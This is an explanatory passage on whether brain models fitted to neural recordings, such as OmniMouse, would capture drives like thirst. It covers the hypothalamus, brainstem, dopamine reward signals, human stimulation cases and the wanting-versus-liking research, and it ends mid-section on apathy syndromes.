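# Missing drive systems in brain models trained on neural recordings: hypothalamus, brainstem and neuromodulators

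## How a brain model is trained on recordings, and what a drive is

A recording-trained model is an artificial neural network fitted to measurements of brain activity so that it predicts what neurons will do next or how they will respond to a picture. Most of the large ones so far are trained on recordings from mice, and some neuroscientists hope to extend the method to the human brain. Besides processing sights and sounds, mice and people get hungry and thirsty, seek some things and avoid others. These wants depend heavily on small clusters of cells deep in the brain, on chemicals that spread widely through it and on signals from the body. Researchers record all of these far less often than they record the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. It is therefore unclear whether a model fitted to brain activity would want anything, or would have only something like human knowledge and perception.

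In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Dan Yamins, a Stanford computer scientist and psychologist who advocates building such a model of the human brain, told Weiler that it "won't have a personality or anything like that". He meant a model of general processes, such as vision, movement, memory and attention, without any particular person's memories. He also wants to use the model to predict how a brain with depression responds to tests and how psychiatric drugs act. Depression often takes away the wish to do things, so whether the model captures wanting matters even to people who don't need it to have a personality.

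### What goes in and what comes out

Electrodes record neurons' brief electrical pulses, called spikes, with millisecond precision, but they reach only the few hundred to few thousand neurons along their track. Calcium imaging uses a fluorescent indicator that brightens when a neuron has been active. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a microscope can follow about a million neurons in mouse cortex this way, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it cannot resolve single neurons. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity indirectly and seconds late. Electrodes inside human brains are used only in clinical settings and sample tiny volumes.

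Before training, researchers usually divide a recording into short time bins and store one number per neuron per bin. Stanford's *Brain-wide Thirst Data*, for example, contains firing rates in 10-millisecond bins, each neuron's brain area and a record of the animal's behaviour.

The network receives part of such a table and has to fill in the rest, and the task depends on which part is hidden. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from 139 mice, uses two versions. In forecasting, the network predicts the last 200 milliseconds of a window from what came before. In co-smoothing, it reconstructs the activity of some neurons from the activity of the others. Some other models also receive the film the animal was watching, and others predict the animal's movements from its neural activity.

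### Scoring a prediction

Spike counts in short bins are small whole numbers, and modellers usually treat them as draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of events that occur at some average rate. For each neuron and bin the network outputs an expected count, λ. If the electrode then registers y spikes, the log-likelihood of that count is

ln P(y | λ) = y ln λ − λ − ln(y!)

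This number rises as λ gets closer to the neuron's actual spike count. Suppose a neuron fires 0, 2 and 1 spikes in three bins, and the network predicted 0.2, 1.8 and 1.0. For comparison, a baseline predicts the neuron's average of 1 spike in every bin.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes observed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Network's λ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | |
| Network's log-likelihood | −0.20 | −1.32 | −1.00 | −2.52 |
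| Baseline's λ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Baseline's log-likelihood | −1.00 | −1.69 | −1.00 | −3.69 |

The network's log-likelihood is 1.18 higher than the baseline's, so it gave this run of counts about 3.2 times the probability that the baseline did. Dividing 1.18 by the three spikes, and by ln 2 to convert to bits, gives 0.57 bits per spike, a common unit in the field. Another common score is the fraction of deviance explained, or D². A forecast that matched every count exactly would have a log-likelihood of −2.31. The network covers 85 per cent of the distance from the baseline to that maximum, so its D² is 0.85.

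Real scores are much lower. On held-out mice, the best of the five models that Andre and colleagues compared reached a D² of 0.19 on co-smoothing and 0.18 on forecasting. Part of the shortfall is unpredictable noise, since a neuron fires irregularly even when its rate is known perfectly. Bits per spike are also hard to interpret. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) converts the underlying log-likelihood into the amount of new recording needed to reject the constant-rate baseline. Among mouse neurons that fire according to head direction, a strongly tuned cell needed about 120 milliseconds and a moderately tuned one about 11 seconds. For the most weakly tuned cell, the model never beat the baseline.

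Training minimizes a loss, which is the same formula with the sign reversed. The slope of the loss with respect to λ is 1 − y/λ. In the first bin above, the slope is 1, so the next adjustment lowers the expected count. In the second it is about −0.11, so the count goes up slightly, and in the third it is zero. The training algorithm uses these slopes to adjust the network's weights, and repeats this over a very large number of bins.

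### OmniMouse

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained OmniMouse, one of the largest models of this kind, on calcium imaging of more than 2.3 million neurons. All the neurons were in the visual cortex, which handles sight. The recordings came from 73 mice over 323 sessions and total more than 150 billion samples of neural activity. The mice were awake, with their heads held still, and could run on a wheel while they watched films, photographs and test patterns.

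OmniMouse is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its input is the film, the animal's behaviour and short stretches of single neurons' activity, each tagged with learned codes for the neuron, session and animal. During training, the researchers hid parts of this input in 119 different patterns. The neural target was always the last second of activity in 3,072 randomly chosen neurons. One network can therefore forecast neural activity from past activity, infer it from neighbouring neurons or predict responses to a film. It can also estimate behaviour from neural activity alone.

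The team built versions with between 1 million and 300 million parameters (adjustable weights). They scored each by the correlation between predicted and actual activity on single trials, without correcting for noise, so even an ideal model would score below 1. The forecasting score rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.25 at 80 million parameters, and was still 0.25 at 300 million. When the models also received the film as input, the scores at those sizes were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.34. Performance on every task kept improving modestly with more data. For example, a 5-million-parameter model's forecasting score was 0.18 after training on 8 sessions and 0.22 after training on all 323. Willeke and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are limited by a shortage of data, unlike language models, where large datasets have allowed most gains to come from increasing model size.

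More data of the same kind would mean more recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The researchers ask for richer tasks and more varied stimuli, and note that their behavioural data cover only spontaneous activity. The scaling curves don't show whether a larger dataset of this sort would teach a network about hunger. The closest human analogue the researchers mention is a 2025 model by d'Ascoli and colleagues, which predicts fMRI responses from video, text and audio.

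### The other route: structural emulation

Structural emulation starts from a map of the neurons and their connections. Researchers preserve a brain after death, slice it, image the slices finely enough to see individual synapses, trace the wiring and run the resulting network on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. A model trained on neural recordings falls between the diary model and an emulation. It learns to match activity inside the brain, which is closer to the causes than a diary is, but its training doesn't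 require it to produce that activity by the same mechanism as the brain.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same work, that an emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, diverse cell types and dynamics at the speed of spiking. Complete wiring maps exist for a millimetre-long worm and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Larger simulations use rules to fill in the missing wiring. One that Dueweke (2025) describes for the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses and covers the whole mouse cortex, but no other part of the brain.

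The structural route has an advantage for the question of wants because dead tissue can be sliced to any depth. A complete map would therefore include the deep nuclei even if no one had ever recorded from them. But electron microscopy, the main imaging method, shows little of the chemistry, such as which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors are on the other side of the synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models still largely omit the action of chemicals such as dopamine.

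### A thirsty mouse

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, kept mice short of water and taught them that licking a spout after one smell would bring a drop of water, while licking after another smell would not. A thirsty mouse licked after the first smell almost every time. After a couple of hundred trials it had drunk enough and stopped licking, although the smell, the spout and the water had not changed.

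A drive is an internal condition that makes an animal seek some outcomes and avoid others. The drive that changed in this experiment was thirst. Cells at the front of the hypothalamus respond to how concentrated the blood is and to angiotensin, a hormone that signals a shortage of fluid. They send this information to the median preoptic nucleus, which relays it to many other parts of the brain. The motivational state is the current level of the animal's drives. In this experiment, the animal was thirsty early in the session and sated at the end.

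Thirst is present before the smell arrives and lasts from trial to trial. A reward signal is briefer. It marks an outcome as better or worse than expected, which changes what the animal does in future. When a mouse new to the task licks and an unexpected drop arrives, the reward signal makes another lick after that smell more likely. The drop is the reward, and its value depends on the drive, since the same water is worth much less to a mouse that has just drunk its fill.

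Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant side of a state. A person can report it, but in a mouse researchers have to infer it from behaviour, such as whether the animal works to escape the state. Allen and colleagues describe activity in the thirst circuit as aversive based on this kind of evidence. A network could in principle reproduce a thirsty mouse's licking without having any affect, so drive and affect need separate words.

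Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, are chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons to their other inputs. In the mouse, an unexpected drop of water typically triggers a burst of dopamine, the best-studied carrier of a reward signal. Noradrenaline rises with alertness. A drive such as thirst can act through neuromodulators but is distinct from them, and it begins with the cells that monitor the blood.

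### Where these parts lie

| Part | Position | What it contributes in the thirsty mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Outer sheet of the brain | Identifies the smell, helps plan the lick |
| Hippocampus | Beneath the cortex | Supports memory of places and events, such as where the water was |
| Hypothalamus | Base of the brain, below the thalamus | Monitors the blood and sends out the thirst signal |
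| Brainstem | Between the rest of the brain and the spinal cord | Moves tongue and jaw, takes in signals from throat and gut |
| Neuromodulatory nuclei | Mostly in the brainstem, one group in the forebrain | Release dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine across wide areas |

Dopamine comes mainly from the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, in the upper brainstem. The locus coeruleus supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, and the raphe nuclei supply most of its serotonin. Acetylcholine comes from the basal forebrain and a few groups of brainstem neurons. These nuclei are small, but their fibres branch over large parts of the brain. Some researchers divide the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that holds the innate drives.

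The visual cortex, where every OmniMouse neuron lies, belongs to the first row of the table.

### What the objective leaves out

OmniMouse's whole training objective fits on one line:

loss = Poisson loss on neurons + 0.1 × squared error on behaviour

The behaviour consists of running speed, pupil position, pupil size and how fast that size is changing. The factor of 0.1 keeps the two terms on a similar scale. Everything in the expression is either a measurement or a prediction of one. If researchers trained a network this way on the thirsty mouse, equally accurate predictions would give the same loss whether or not the mouse got its water on that trial, although the two outcomes affect the mouse's own learning very differently.

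Andre and colleagues include reward in their tests only as a label for the network to predict. The mouse received water after a correct trial, and the network has to infer from the neurons' activity whether the mouse was rewarded. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, programmers train a network on the consequences of its own actions, and the reward enters the weight update itself, making the actions that led to it more likely.

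The training loss isn't a drive, because it acts on the network from outside and only during training. Once the researchers fix the weights, nothing adjusts the network to reduce its error, and a network like OmniMouse cannot make its neurons easier to predict.

A model can learn to represent a quantity that is missing from its training objective. Language models learn grammar from text, although their loss has no term for it. The same smell produced different activity in thirsty and sated mice, so a network that did not account for thirst would mispredict the neurons in one state or the other, and training to reduce that error would push it towards some internal stand-in for thirst. For this to happen, the recordings must include animals at different levels of thirst. If every mouse in the dataset were equally thirsty, the network could absorb the effect of thirst into each neuron's average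 rate without representing thirst as something that varies.

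## How the hypothalamus and brainstem produce wants

The thirst that changed the mouse's licking begins in small clusters of cells that monitor its blood. Neuroscientists have traced the signal from those cells to drinking, and thirst is now one of the best understood drives.

### From the blood to a drink

The concentration of dissolved salts and other particles in the blood, called its osmolality, normally stays near 285 milliosmoles per kilogram in people and rises when the body loses water. A rise of 5 to 10 units, roughly 2 to 4 per cent, makes people thirsty, according to the clinical review *Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit*. Armstrong and Kavouras (2019), in *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, write that people begin to feel thirsty after losing 1 to 2 per cent of their body mass.

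The detectors sit in two small structures at the front of the brain, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis (OVLT). In most of the brain, blood vessel walls keep many substances in the blood away from the neurons, but these two structures lie outside that barrier. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes the sensing molecules, which include a sodium channel called Nax, found in the glial cells that support neurons, and other channels such as TRPV1 and TRPV4.

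Bleeding removes water and salt together, so it can leave the blood's salt concentration unchanged, but it raises levels of the hormone angiotensin II. Another review, *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, reports that cells in the subfornical organ carry receptors for this hormone, and that the same neurons in the OVLT can respond to both the hormone and concentrated salt. Two chemically unrelated signs of the same need therefore come together very early in the circuit.

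Both structures connect to the median preoptic nucleus. Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement*, confirmed this in mice using a modified rabies virus that travels backwards across a single synapse. Neighbouring neurons regulate body temperature and other functions, so the team also needed a way to identify the thirst cells. They injected mice with concentrated salt water and looked for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. About 81 per cent of the neurons containing Fos also expressed the gene Adcyap1, so they used that gene to target the thirst cells.

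Fibres run from the median preoptic nucleus to several parts of the hypothalamus and to the paraventricular thalamus, a strip of cells near the middle of the brain. Some of these hypothalamic areas contain neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. The signal also reaches the cortex. Armstrong and Kavouras compared ten brain-imaging studies of thirsty people and found that two cortical areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate, were active in at least half of the studies. They caution that none of the ten reported controlling for swallowing or tongue movements, which activate some of the same areas.

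Armstrong and Kavouras report that dehydrated people drink their fill in 3 to 10 minutes, while their blood can take 15 to 50 minutes to return to normal. Signals from the mouth and throat reduce thirst before the blood recovers. In mice, the thirst neurons of the subfornical organ become slightly less active with each lick of water.

### Switching thirst on with light

To test whether these cells cause drinking, Leib and colleagues gave them a light-sensitive channel and placed an optical fibre above them. When the light came on, well-hydrated mice began to drink eagerly. They chose water over salt water, and they pressed a lever three times for each drop when this was required. Control mice, whose neurons carried only a fluorescent protein, did not respond to the light.

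There are two classic explanations of why such activity would lead to drinking. Deprivation might make water more rewarding, as hunger makes food taste better. Or thirst itself might be unpleasant, so that animals drink to get rid of it. The psychologist Clark Hull developed this second idea, called drive reduction, in the 1940s. Leib and colleagues tested it by leaving the light on continuously and giving the mice a lever that paused it. The mice learned to press this lever and largely ignored a dummy lever. They pressed about 850 times on average to stop stimulation of the median preoptic nucleus, compared with 169 times for the subfornical organ and 134 for the OVLT. Given two chambers, they also avoided the one where the light switched on.

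The researchers then stimulated the nerve endings of the median preoptic neurons in three of their target areas, and the mice drank in every case. In the paraventricular and lateral parts of the hypothalamus, the light also raised blood pressure and made the mice avoid the chamber. In the paraventricular thalamus it did neither. A mouse can therefore drink avidly without showing any sign of finding its state unpleasant, at least when an experimenter activates only part of the circuit. Stimulating any one of these outputs was also not enough to make the mice press a lever to stop it. Leib and colleagues suggest that several pathways may each contribute to the unpleasantness.

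Light forces many neurons to fire together at a rhythm the experimenter chooses, so these results show what the circuit can do. The circuit's natural activity fits the same account. It is high in a thirsty mouse and falls as the mouse drinks.

Hunger seems to work differently from thirst. The activity of AgRP cells, the best-known hunger neurons, drops as soon as a mouse detects food, before it has eaten, and does not fall further during the meal. Mice will work to switch these cells on. The evidence is mixed, though, because Betley and colleagues had earlier described hunger neurons as carrying a negative signal, as thirst neurons do. Either way, a modeller could not simply reuse the thirst mechanism for hunger.

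### How an outcome becomes a lesson

The reward signal that teaches a mouse to lick after the right smell comes mainly from dopamine neurons. In the standard account, their firing tracks the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives, V(now) is the future reward the animal expects in its present situation, and V(next) is what it expects in the situation that follows. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The animal then corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the error:

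V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose the smell has no value at first, a drop of water is worth 1 to a thirsty mouse, and α is 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that γ is 1 and nothing follows the drop, so V(next) is 0.

| Trial | Value of the smell before | Reward | Error when water is due | Value of the smell after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
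| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 11, water withheld | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.71 |

There is also an error when the smell arrives. The mouse cannot foresee the smell, so V(now) is 0 at that moment. No water has come yet, so the error equals the value the smell has acquired. This error is 0 on the first trial and 0.89 on the eleventh. Over training, the error moves from the water to the smell.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded this pattern in monkeys in the 1990s. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and when the expected juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate. In later experiments, researchers used light to add bursts of dopamine activity in rats. The rats learned about cues they would otherwise have ignored, which shows that the bursts can cause learning. Some dopamine neurons do not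 fit the formula, because they respond to unpleasant events or to movement.

The formula takes r as given, but r depends on the state of the body. Water is worth 1 in the table because the mouse is thirsty. If a sated mouse values the same drop at 0.1, the drop produces an error of −0.79 after ten trials of training. The hypothalamus and brainstem are the obvious candidates for setting r, since they monitor the blood and connect to the dopamine neurons. The fall in thirst-circuit activity during drinking might itself act as the reward, but Leib and colleagues did not record dopamine, so their experiments did not test this.

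### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has built a general theory of the brain that divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless early in life and becomes useful through experience. He estimates that these parts make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. The steering subsystem runs innate reactions and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, a squirrel and a person may have broadly similar learning algorithms but want different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

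One of his arguments is that innate reactions need their own sensory detectors. A mouse flees from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it may be a bird of prey. The genome could not connect the escape circuit to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent such shapes, because which neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen. The brainstem has its own detector, the superior colliculus.

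Chen and Macosko (2026), two biologists at the Broad Institute, have since tried to ground the theory in cell types. Their paper, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, is a February preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so their support for it is not independent.

Researchers can now sort neurons into types by the genes that each cell has switched on. Atlases of the whole mouse brain made in this way contain thousands of types, and the greatest variety lies deep in the brain. Different patches of cortex are built from largely the same types, while most small nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types found nowhere else. Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of types there, and describe the relation as a power law:

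types = c × neuronsᵇ

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship between the number of neurons and the number of cell types is a straight line with slope b. The reported slope is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so types increase much more slowly than neurons. In the steering subsystem, it is above 1. For example, using invented values, if b were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types. If b were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many.

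They explain the difference by function. The cortex gains capacity by repeating a general-purpose module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding parameters, whereas a steering circuit has a specific job and needs parts made for it. In swallowing, one of their examples, a circuit in the lower brainstem has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and stomach contents.

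Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as the organism's reward function, the rule that scores outcomes in reinforcement learning. The chess program AlphaZero learns all of its strategy from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal's reward function needs far more terms, which in their account include pain, thirst, itch, nausea and loneliness. If they are right, a model fitted only to the cortex would reflect what the cortex learned from the reward function but would not include the function itself.

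### Electrodes in the human midbrain and hypothalamus

A few patients who had electrodes deep in their brains for treatment or diagnosis have described what stimulation of these regions feels like.

Bejjani, Damier and colleagues (1999), in *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*, treated a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. The lowest of the four contacts on her left-side electrode lay in the substantia nigra, 2 millimetres below the site where stimulation relieved her symptoms. When the doctors switched that contact on, her face showed deep sadness within five seconds. She wept, and said that everything was useless and that she no longer wished to live. The feeling passed less than 90 seconds after they switched it off, and for the next few minutes she laughed and joked. She stayed alert throughout and remembered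 the whole episode.

The team repeated the test on two later days and got the same result. Pretending to start or stop the current had no effect. Bejjani and colleagues doubted that a lack of dopamine explained the reaction, partly because the patient had not been depressed when her Parkinson's symptoms were at their worst. They suspected other neurons in the same area, or fibres passing through it. None of the 19 other patients they tested reacted this way, and neither did this patient when they stimulated her right side.

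Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022), in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, stimulated a patient's brain near the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region where stimulation makes animals attack. The patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. Single pulses at the same site evoked responses in the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and parts of the frontal cortex.

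This is only one patient, but the report bears on an old dispute about whether stimulating the hypothalamus produces emotion or only outward movements. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, recounts how Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus in cats and concluded that their reactions were mechanical, without real emotion. The displays ended as soon as the current did, and cats still behaved emotionally after he removed the hypothalamus. The reports from patients count against the idea that stimulation produces only outward movements, but they don't explain how Masserman's cats could show emotion without a hypothalamus.

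Neudorfer and colleagues studied a larger group, 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease who had electrodes near the fornix, a bundle of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. They mapped 627 immediate bodily and behavioural responses to stimulation and found that different symptoms came from separate clusters of sites. This fits the idea of many specialised circuits packed closely together, although an electrode in this area also stimulates fibres running to and from the hippocampus.

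### Disputes about the division

A large number of cell types shows that a region does many separate things, but not that any of them is setting rewards. The retina, an example from Chen and Macosko's own paper, has dozens of neuron types, each tuned to some feature of the image, and assigns no rewards. Swallowing is a movement, and it needs specialised cells too. The thalamus raises a different difficulty, because the atlases place it among the most diverse regions but it is not on Chen and Macosko's list of steering structures.

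Besides counting, Chen and Macosko support the reward claim with rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. This is much better evidence, though each experiment covers only one drive. One of their examples, a study of breathing, concerns sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which lie outside the brain. They cite no cell group for compassion or curiosity, which they also place in the steering subsystem. Their proposal has reasonable support for bodily needs but is closer to a conjecture for more complicated motives.

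Steering circuits also change with experience, which complicates the view that they are innate and fixed. Chen and Macosko cite work on puberty, on the rewiring of feeding circuits by the hormone leptin, and on dominance in mice, where experience strengthens synapses in the hypothalamus. They argue that such changes resemble updating a few variables in a program, whereas the cortex learns open-ended content. This distinction is plausible, but the cellular mechanism can be the same in both places. The difference would then lie in how much a circuit can learn, which their paper doesn't measure. A brain model with a standard hypothalamus copied from an atlas would therefore miss some of the settings that make one animal's priorities differ from another's.

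Another objection is that much of what people want is learned. Nobody is born wanting money or good exam results, and the cortex and amygdala help attach value to such things. *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports that stimulating the amygdala evokes a range of emotions and also affects breathing, the heart and the gut. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, stimulation at seven electrode contacts in three patients, four in the hippocampus and three in the insula, produced feelings of depression. The amygdala, hippocampus and insula all belong to the learning subsystem, the insula as part of its cortex.

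Byrnes's theory allows for learned value. In the worked example, the value of the smell is learned, and only r comes from outside. He argues that a goal such as getting out of debt arises from both innate drives and learned concepts, because the steering subsystem contains no concept of debt. He also accepts that the hypothalamus and brainstem use signals from the cortex to compute rewards, and that assigning a particular connection to one side of the boundary can be somewhat arbitrary.

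The stimulation results cannot show where a feeling originates, because current spreads along connections in both directions. An electrode in the hippocampus might produce a feeling through the hypothalamus, and the shame that Parvizi and colleagues evoked by stimulating the hypothalamus might depend on the frontal and insular areas that responded to the same stimulation.

Constructionist theories of emotion question whether the brain contains innate circuits for particular emotions at all. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues that people construct emotions such as anger from bodily sensations and learned concepts. Her article *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotional Expressions?* disputes the belief that each basic emotion has its own inborn facial expression. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the article, *Was Darwin Wrong About Emotions?*,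 quotes her as wanting to remind readers of the evidence against this belief, such as evidence that people don't scowl only when they are angry.

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes accepts part of each position. He thinks Ekman, the psychologist best known for defending universal expressions, is right about innate behaviours in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Barrett is right about emotion concepts, which people learn and which he places mainly in the cortex. He points out that facial expressions correlate with situations better than chance but not perfectly, which rules out only the extreme version of each view.

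The two accounts differ little over thirst, which has identified sensors and reflects a need that biologists can measure, but they differ more over shame. Parvizi's patient used a learned word, and the electrode may have evoked an unpleasant bodily state that the patient's cortex then named.

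## Patients and animals in whom knowledge and wanting come apart

If some parts of the brain learn about the world and others produce wanting, damage should sometimes remove the wanting and leave the knowledge. Some neurological patients come close to this condition, and geneticists have bred mice that have it. Some animals and children have the opposite condition, with drives but little or no cortex.

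### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. Neurons that make noradrenaline use the same enzyme, so the researchers restored it in those cells, leaving the mice short only of dopamine. A few weeks after birth the mice became inactive and stopped feeding, and without treatment they died at three to four weeks of age.

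The mice's dopamine neurons looked normal, and so did most features of the striatum, the large structure beneath the cortex where many of these neurons' fibres end. Zhou and Palmiter then injected L-DOPA, which the missing enzyme normally makes and neurons convert into dopamine. Within minutes the mice became more active and ate more than normal mice did, and with continued treatment they grew almost normally. The brain can evidently build the circuits for feeding without dopamine, but it needs dopamine to use them.

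Each dose wears off after about ten hours, according to Palmiter's *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (2008). The review *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that 10 per cent of the normal dopamine level in the striatum is enough for the mice to eat normally and survive.

The mice can barely move, which probably contributes to their starvation but doesn't fully explain it. In *Viral gene delivery selectively restores feeding and prevents lethality of dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka, Mandel and colleagues (1999) used viruses to carry the genes for tyrosine hydroxylase and a helper enzyme into the striatum. The mice then fed themselves for several months, although their activity and coordination recovered only partly. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is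 maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, dopamine-deficient mice still started meals about as often as normal mice, even 72 hours after their last dose. They ate much less at those meals and had trouble with hard pellets. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of the 1995 result.

Other parts of feeding survive more clearly in mice without dopamine. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) reports that when experimenters lowered the sugar available to these mice's cells, their blood glucose responded normally, but unlike other mice they did not eat. They also strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. Mice without dopamine can thus detect that they need food and tell which food is better.

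### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including the psychologist Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, an animal without dopamine stops eating because food no longer tastes good. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching the faces of rats, which lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that how much an animal chooses to eat depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure, so the researchers put the sweet or bitter liquid straight into the rat's mouth.

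*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips normally at a sweet taste. They could also still learn that something good had become bad, and gaped at the taste after training that turned them against it. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made rats eat eagerly but did not increase their signs of pleasure.

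Berridge's group found places in the brain where they could increase signs of pleasure such as lip-licking. These "hedonic hotspots" are each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and lie in the cortex, the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum), the ventral pallidum and the brainstem. Opioids and some other chemicals injected there doubled or tripled the lip-licking, but dopamine never did.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses "wanting" in quotation marks for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal at that moment. He separates this from more deliberate wanting, which is having a goal based on memory and expectation. The two usually occur together, but the pull depends on dopamine and the state of the body.

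In one experiment, rats learned that whenever a metal lever came out of the wall, a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to drain sodium from the rats' bodies, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, before they had tasted the salt again. They had learned nothing new about the lever, but the change in their bodies was enough to make them pursue it. In the simplest version of the prediction-error account of dopamine, the lever would have kept its bad value until they tasted the salt again.

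Leib and colleagues' experiments on thirsty mice gave some support to Hull's idea of drive reduction, but Berridge thinks a need acts mainly by making particular things more attractive. In some studies, hungry rats would not press a lever for food delivered directly into the stomach, although it met their need, but they pressed if a sweet taste came with it. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their usual meals and became obese. Berridge predicts that thirst will also prove separable from unpleasantness, and the mice that drank without avoiding the stimulation chamber are a partial example.

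In people, drugs that block dopamine receptors lower ratings of how much they want more cocaine, heroin or food, but not of how much they like it. Robinson and Berridge add that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine neurons, give normal pleasure ratings to milkshakes even when they are apathetic. Too much stimulation increases wanting instead. At least 15 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, without seeming to enjoy these activities more. Electrical stimulation gave one man an urge to do something he already knew about. When doctors first switched on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day.

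These findings have two limits. First, the 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows from how rewarding a thing is, and that the two separate mostly when drugs, electrodes or disease disturb the dopamine system. Second, facial expressions may not always indicate pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that rats with surgically disconnected forebrains, and infants born without most of the brain above the brainstem, still make the expressions for sweetness. Either pleasure begins very low in the brain or the expression can occur without it. Berridge allows for this by treating "liking" as a reaction that may or may not come with a feeling.

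### Apathy with a normal IQ

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients who did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. Neurologists call the syndrome auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a 2019 case report, describes its main features as a lack of initiative, flattened emotion and a feeling of mental emptiness, which lift temporarily when another person prompts the patient. Many patients also have trouble planning and organising, but some have an intact intellect. Few patients recover much.

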